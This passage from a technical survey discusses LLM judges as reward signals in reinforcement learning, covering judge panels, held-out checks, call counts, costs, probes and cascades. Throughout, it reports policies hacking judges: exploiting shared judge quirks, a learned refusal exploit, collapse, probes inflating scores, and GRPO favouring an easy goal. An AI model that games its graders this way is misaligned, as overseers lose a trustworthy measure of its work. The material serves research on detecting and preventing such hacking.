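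The filter has the opposite weakness, because when judges disagree it discards a valid objection along with the mistaken score. In one of these runs, a rubric required the answer to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother should not be overridden. The policy generated an argument that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Taking the minimum would have given the answer a low score and discouraged it, whereas the filter gave it an advantage of zero. Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that the filter could exclude cases in which one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the others miss.

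A plain average has another problem when one judge's standard is easier to meet than another's. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that combine a hard goal, such as correctness, with an easy one, such as brevity. It proves, for a simplified policy with three possible actions, that GRPO drives the policy toward the easy goal whenever the combination treats both goals alike and rewards meeting just one of them. In the paper's experiments, one model trained on the sum of the two rewards solved 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 58% when brevity counted only for correct answers.

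Their rewards were not judges, but the argument also applies to a lenient judge paired with a strict one. Averaging their scores rewards the policy for satisfying the lenient judge alone, so training may go no further than that. Taking the minimum or requiring unanimity doesn't reward this, and neither would a rule that counted the lenient judge's verdict only after the strict judge had passed the answer.

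Some newer methods try to remove the shared bias itself. *CARE* (2026) models hidden factors, such as verbosity, that sway all the judges at once. *VoirDire* (2026) proves that it is impossible to tell from the judges' scores alone whether the judges agree because of quality or a shared bias. It therefore edits answers in ways that shouldn't affect the scores, observes how the scores change, and gives less weight to whatever responds to the edits. On fixed answers, this raised accuracy by up to 5.3 points over existing ways of combining judges. During training, it would work only against features that someone had thought to edit.

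### A panel in the reward or a panel held out

A trainer with several judges can put them all in the reward or keep some out of it to check the policy. Each judge added to the reward reduces what the policy gains from exploiting any one judge's quirks, but if all of them are added, no independent judge remains to show when the policy has found a quirk they share. A held-out panel doesn't change what the policy learns, but it can reveal that the training score has diverged from the other judges' scores, which is how Mahmoud and colleagues detected hacking of GPT-4o-mini.

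The experiments favor holding some judges out of the panel, even though the second judge in RaRE helped much more as part of the reward than as a filter. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek only decided which rollouts to drop, the HealthBench score was 0.342, against 0.339 without DeepSeek. Grading with GLM-5.3-Flash, a judge outside the panel, showed that about three points of GPT-4o-mini's own result depended on the grader. Without that check, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek would have looked equally good as training judges.

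The judges used to check a policy should make different errors from the judges used to train it, and choosing a different model does not guarantee this. Eisenstein and colleagues first checked their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. They found more reward hacking when they switched to PaLM 2, which had not seen those data. A trainer could measure how strongly the judges' errors correlate on labeled answers, then hold out the judges whose errors correlate least with those of the training judges. The trainer would need to repeat the measurement on answers from later in training, when the errors are different.

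Even a well-chosen panel can miss an exploit that works on all its judges. GPT-4.1, for example, missed the refusal exploit that Liu, Yu and colleagues' policy had learned from other judges. Weak and strong rubric judges also tend to make similar mistakes. Detecting such an exploit takes evidence other than a judge's opinion, but a small amount may be enough. When Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer into 10% of the grading prompts, the late collapse disappeared. With only 1%, accuracy slipped slightly but did not collapse. Adding three more judges had not prevented the collapse.

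## The cost of extra judge calls in training

The number of judge calls multiplies when a panel adds judges, or when a judge compares pairs in both orders, grades criteria one at a time or repeats the same judgment. Evaluation requires these calls once for a fixed set of answers, but training requires them at every step.

### Counting the calls

For pointwise grading, the number of calls per training step is

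calls = prompts × rollouts × criteria × judges × repeats

Here "rollouts" is the number per prompt, and "criteria" is 1 if the judge reads the whole rubric in a single call. For pairwise grading, G rollouts form G(G − 1)/2 pairs, so comparing all of them takes

calls = prompts × G(G − 1)/2 × orders × judges

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run of RuscaRL, a method that puts part of the rubric in the policy's prompt early in training and gradually withdraws it. Each step used 64 medical prompts with 8 rollouts each. The judge graded each rollout on an average of 11.5 criteria, with one call per criterion, which makes 64 × 8 × 11.5 = 5,888 calls per step. A panel of three judges would make 17,664. Comparing each prompt's 28 pairs of rollouts in both orders would take 64 × 28 × 2 = 3,584 calls with one judge and 10,752 with three.

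The pairwise count is lower only because the groups are small. Comparing all pairs in both orders takes more calls than grading criteria separately once G − 1 exceeds the number of criteria, where G is the number of rollouts per prompt. With G = 16, pairwise comparison would take 15,360 calls, against 11,776 for grading criteria separately.

The number of calls is also a poor measure of how much text the judge reads. The table is based on the assumptions that the instructions and the user's prompt together take 500 tokens, each answer takes 1,000 and each criterion takes 50, and that a pairwise judge reads the whole rubric.

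| Procedure | Calls, one judge | Calls, three judges | Input tokens, one judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one call | 512 | 1,536 | 1.1 million |
| Each criterion separately | 5,888 | 17,664 | 9.1 million |
| Comparison with one fixed answer, one order | 512 | 1,536 | 1.6 million |
| All pairs, one order | 1,792 | 5,376 | 5.5 million |
| All pairs, both orders | 3,584 | 10,752 | 11.0 million |

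Comparing all pairs in both orders takes 39% fewer calls than grading each criterion separately, but the judge reads more text.

### From calls to money

API providers charge by the token, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* had three inexpensive language models grade the same answers, both one criterion at a time and with whole rubrics. Grading each criterion separately took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.82 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.79 times with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1.23 times with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

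The main reason is that a judge reasons about every criterion and explains its verdict whether it grades criteria separately or together, so grading whole rubrics reduced output tokens by only about a third. Prompt caching, a discount on text that repeats the opening of an earlier request, also lowered costs with Luna and DeepSeek. Without it, separate grading would have cost 2.36 times as much with Luna.

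A trainer could probably save more money through caching than the researchers did in these tests. Their requests put the criterion before the answer, so the cache covered little more than the shared instructions, and they paid again for the answer with every criterion. If the criterion came last, the cache could cover the answer too. In the example above, separate grading would then use 1.1 million new input tokens, the same as whole-rubric grading, plus cached tokens charged at a discount.

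*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) saved judge calls by scoring all criteria together. The study trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent that plans, searches, reviews its evidence and writes a report. For each question, one call writes criteria for all four stages, and then one call per rollout scores all of them. A batch of 32 questions with 8 rollouts each therefore takes 32 + 256 = 288 calls, before retries. Scoring ten criteria separately would take 2,560 calls, each including the long record of the agent's work.

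Li and colleagues estimate that their judging costs 60–70% less than judging for DR Tulu, an earlier research agent whose trainers scored each criterion separately. The two projects used different judges at different prices, so the saving can't be attributed entirely to making fewer calls. The call count also leaves out a second training task, in which the agent learns to write lessons from its past attempts and a judge scores the lessons.

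Grading the whole rubric in one call could make a judge easier to exploit, because one impressive passage can sway every verdict. Separate calls protect against this only partly, since the judge still sees the passage in each of them. On fixed answers, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found no consistent loss of accuracy from grading whole rubrics. Of 27 comparisons, two showed a clear gain, two showed a clear loss and 23 showed no clear difference. Policies have hacked judges in both formats. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the hacked judge was GPT-4o-mini grading single criteria, and in Liu, Yu and colleagues' runs, it was a judge reading whole rubrics.

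### From calls to hours

In the RuscaRL run, each step took about 40 seconds to generate the rollouts, 60 to grade them and 15 to update the policy. Zhou and colleagues say that grading roughly doubles the cost of training, and it does roughly double the time per step. But the judge, Qwen3-32B, needed its own machine with eight GPUs, as many as the policy used. If both machines stay reserved throughout, the GPU time per step is 4.2 times what it would be without grading.

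Much of that time is idle, because the judge waits during generation and the policy waits during grading. Asynchronous grading reduces the waiting by sending each answer to the judge as soon as it is finished, while the policy writes others. The time per step then becomes

max(generation, grading) + update = max(40, 60) + 15 = 75 seconds

The table also includes a lighter judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token and finishes grading in 18 seconds. This judge is also assumed to occupy a full machine.

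| Judge in Zhou and colleagues | Seconds per step | GPU-seconds per step | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (generation and update only) | 55 | 440 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 115 | 1,840 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, asynchronous | 75 | 1,200 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73 | 1,168 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, asynchronous | 55 | 880 | – |

The asynchronous times are calculated rather than measured, and they are slightly too low because the judge can't start until the first answer is finished or stop until the last one arrives. A trainer can avoid this delay by generating the next batch before the current update, but the policy then learns from answers written by a slightly older version of itself. Otherwise, asynchronous grading shouldn't affect whether a bias correction keeps working, because the judge gives the same scores to the same answers.

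Asynchronous grading helps less when grading is already the slowest part of a step. A panel of three judges like Qwen3-32B, sharing one machine, would take 180 seconds to grade, so even an asynchronous step would take 195 seconds. Giving each judge its own machine would bring the step back to 75 seconds but require 32 GPUs instead of 16.

Judging through an API requires no extra GPUs but can leave the policy's GPUs idle. Li and colleagues' main run took 20 days and 10,368 GPU-hours. After the first week, they cut it from 32 GPUs to 16 because API limits were reducing throughput. Their agent also used search APIs, so the judge may not have been the bottleneck.

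### Cheaper judges

On fixed answers, the lighter, faster judge in the RuscaRL experiments agreed with medical experts almost as well as Qwen3-32B did, with a Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement) of 0.74 against 0.76 across 940 criteria. But the policy trained with the lighter judge scored 7.5 points lower on HealthBench than the one trained with Qwen3-32B. Training started from a score of 23.4, so using the lighter judge lost almost a quarter of the improvement. Zhou and colleagues call this a slight degradation, although it is larger than the 4.4 points that RuscaRL added to ordinary rubric training.

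Agreement with the experts would not have predicted this loss, because the judge gpt-oss-120b also had a kappa of 0.74 and its policy scored 56.6. Qwen3-235B reached a kappa of 0.80, but its policy also scored 56.6, so spending more on a judge stopped helping at some point. The policies were scored at the end of training, on a benchmark that uses rubrics, so the scores don't show which judge would have kept working longest as a reward or whether the policies got worse in ways the rubrics don't cover.

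A probe takes even less compute because it generates no text. A language model reads the prompt, the answer and one criterion, and a small classifier uses the model's internal state at the last token to estimate the probability that the answer meets the criterion. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained such a classifier on 3,766 GPT-4o verdicts, which cost about $2.43, and left the language model unchanged.

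Qwen3-4B-Base was then trained on science questions with GRPO, once with a 1.7-billion-parameter probe as the judge and once with an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts. The probe used 2.33 hours of judge time and the larger judge used 24.98 hours. Elapsed time differed much less, at 8 hours 52 minutes with the probe and 11 hours 12 minutes with the larger judge, because many judge calls ran in parallel and the rest of the training took the same work.

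The policy trained with the probe also did better, scoring 0.643 on the science rubrics, against 0.594 for the other policy and 0.232 before training. This doesn't establish that the probe is a better judge, because there was only one run per judge, the confidence intervals overlap, and GPT-4o both supplied the probe's labels and graded the final answers. A policy that learned to satisfy an imitation of GPT-4o would have an advantage when GPT-4o did the grading. The probe-trained policy's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%, so at least some of the improvement was real.

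The probe also showed signs of becoming too generous. In a sample of rollouts from step 800, it gave an average score of 0.911, while GPT-4o gave the same policy 0.643 on test questions. For the 8B judge that wrote out its verdicts, the two figures were 0.706 and 0.594. The questions differed and the sample covered only eight groups of rollouts, so the comparison is rough.

The clearest failure came from the larger 8B probe. It agreed with GPT-4o on fixed answers better than the 1.7B probe did, but the policy trained with it scored only 0.506, the lowest of the five trained policies. By step 800, the probe was giving nearly every sampled rollout full marks, and the standard deviation of scores within a group was only 0.0005. GRPO scales up these differences, even though they probably carry little information about quality.

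A trainer could also use a cascade, in which a cheap judge gives most verdicts and an expensive judge handles only the uncertain ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this with Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev graded all nine test sets for $0.063, while Luna cost 29 times as much and Gemini 325 times as much. On seven of the nine sets, a cascade that started with Jev matched the best language model judge for less than half its cost.

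If a cascade were used in training, the cheap judge's confident errors would never reach the expensive judge, so the policy could keep earning reward for them. Sending confident verdicts to the expensive judge might not help much either, because the language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Having the expensive judge regrade a small random sample of those verdicts would at least reveal errors that it doesn't share.

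### Fewer verdicts

With 8 rollouts per prompt, comparing each rollout with one fixed answer in a single order takes 8 judge calls, while comparing all pairs in both orders takes 56. But the fixed-answer method gives each rollout only one win or loss, so GRPO rewards a narrow winner and an excellent one equally. The policy can also surpass the fixed answer, and it can exploit the judge's position bias if its rollouts always appear in the same position.

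A compromise would be to arrange the eight rollouts in a circle and compare each with the next. This also takes eight calls per prompt, and every rollout appears once in each position. The opponents improve along with the policy, but two verdicts per rollout are still a noisy measure of quality.

A trainer who grades criteria separately can also skip some of them. Permanently removing half of each rubric's criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 52.0 to 43.2 in Zhou and colleagues' runs with ordinary rubric training, averaged over three runs. Rubric Dropout instead changes which criteria are dropped at every step. If the trainer chooses them before grading, a 50% dropout rate would cut RuscaRL's 5,888 calls to about 2,944. Dropout also reduced the late decline in Yang, Guo and colleagues' 8B runs, so it might improve durability as well as reducing calls.

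When there is an answer key, a judge can have a smaller role. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026) rewarded a search agent for matching the correct answer exactly. They used a judge, gpt-oss-120b, only to divide the credit for a success among the agent's searches. A policy that fools this judge can shift credit between searches but can't get a wrong answer counted as correct.

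The method needs verdicts only for successful rollouts, which contained about 15,800 search rounds over the whole run. This is fewer than the judge calls in three steps of RuscaRL. Wang and colleagues describe the extra computation as manageable.

### What a fixed budget should buy

None of these studies holds cost equal while comparing more calls to a weak judge, one stronger judge and held-out checks. One of Xie and colleagues' two judges used more than ten times as much judge time as the other, and Liu, Harrington and colleagues' panels made about twice as many calls as the single judges they beat. A fair test could start from a weak judge and give every run the same extra money to spend on repeated grading, a more expensive judge or regular checks with a gold judge. Outside graders would then compare the policies each trainer would have chosen as best.

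Repeated grading is the easiest option to assess, because it reduces only random error. Let v be the spread of true quality among a prompt's rollouts, e the typical size of the judge's random error, r the cost of generating and training on one rollout, and j the cost of grading it once. If the judge grades each rollout k times, the noise in the update for a fixed budget is roughly proportional to

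(v² + e²/k) × (r + kj)

This is smallest when k = (e/v) × √(r/j). In the RuscaRL run, generation and updating took 55 seconds and grading took 60, on machines of equal size. A second round of grading would therefore be worthwhile only if the judge's random error were at least about 1.5 times as large as the real differences between answers. Below that, it would be more useful to put the same compute into sampling more rollouts and grading each one once.

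Repeated calls to the same judge leave its biases unchanged unless something varies between calls, such as the order of the score descriptions. Adding different judges can also help, but Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

There is better evidence for using a stronger judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B stopped the exploitation rate from rising. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, moving from a 7B judge to Qwen3-32B raised the HealthBench score from 45.3 to 56.4. The gains leveled off above Qwen3-32B, which suggests that a trainer shouldn't simply choose the largest judge available. Agreement on fixed answers is a poor guide to choosing a judge, so short trial runs with several judges would be better.

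Held-out checks can be cheap even with an expensive judge. Suppose a gold judge costs 20 times as much per answer as the training judge. In a run with 512 rollouts per step, using the gold judge to check 100 answers every 50 steps would add about 8% to the judging bill. Scoring every rollout with a second training judge that costs the same as the first would add 100%. Li and colleagues estimated that 30 evaluations on 1,000 HealthBench questions each would cost more than $3,000, or about 10 cents per answer, and used 100 questions per benchmark instead.

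Small checks detect only large declines. If scores vary between answers with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 100 answers has a standard error of 0.03. That is precise enough to detect the 21.5-point fall in Yang, Guo and colleagues' science run, but not the fall from 0.379 to 0.360 in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run. Using the same questions at every check makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

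A check is useful only if the trainer acts on the result, and doing so can save money. The science run without dropout peaked near step 200 of 600, so stopping it there would have avoided about two thirds of its judge calls.
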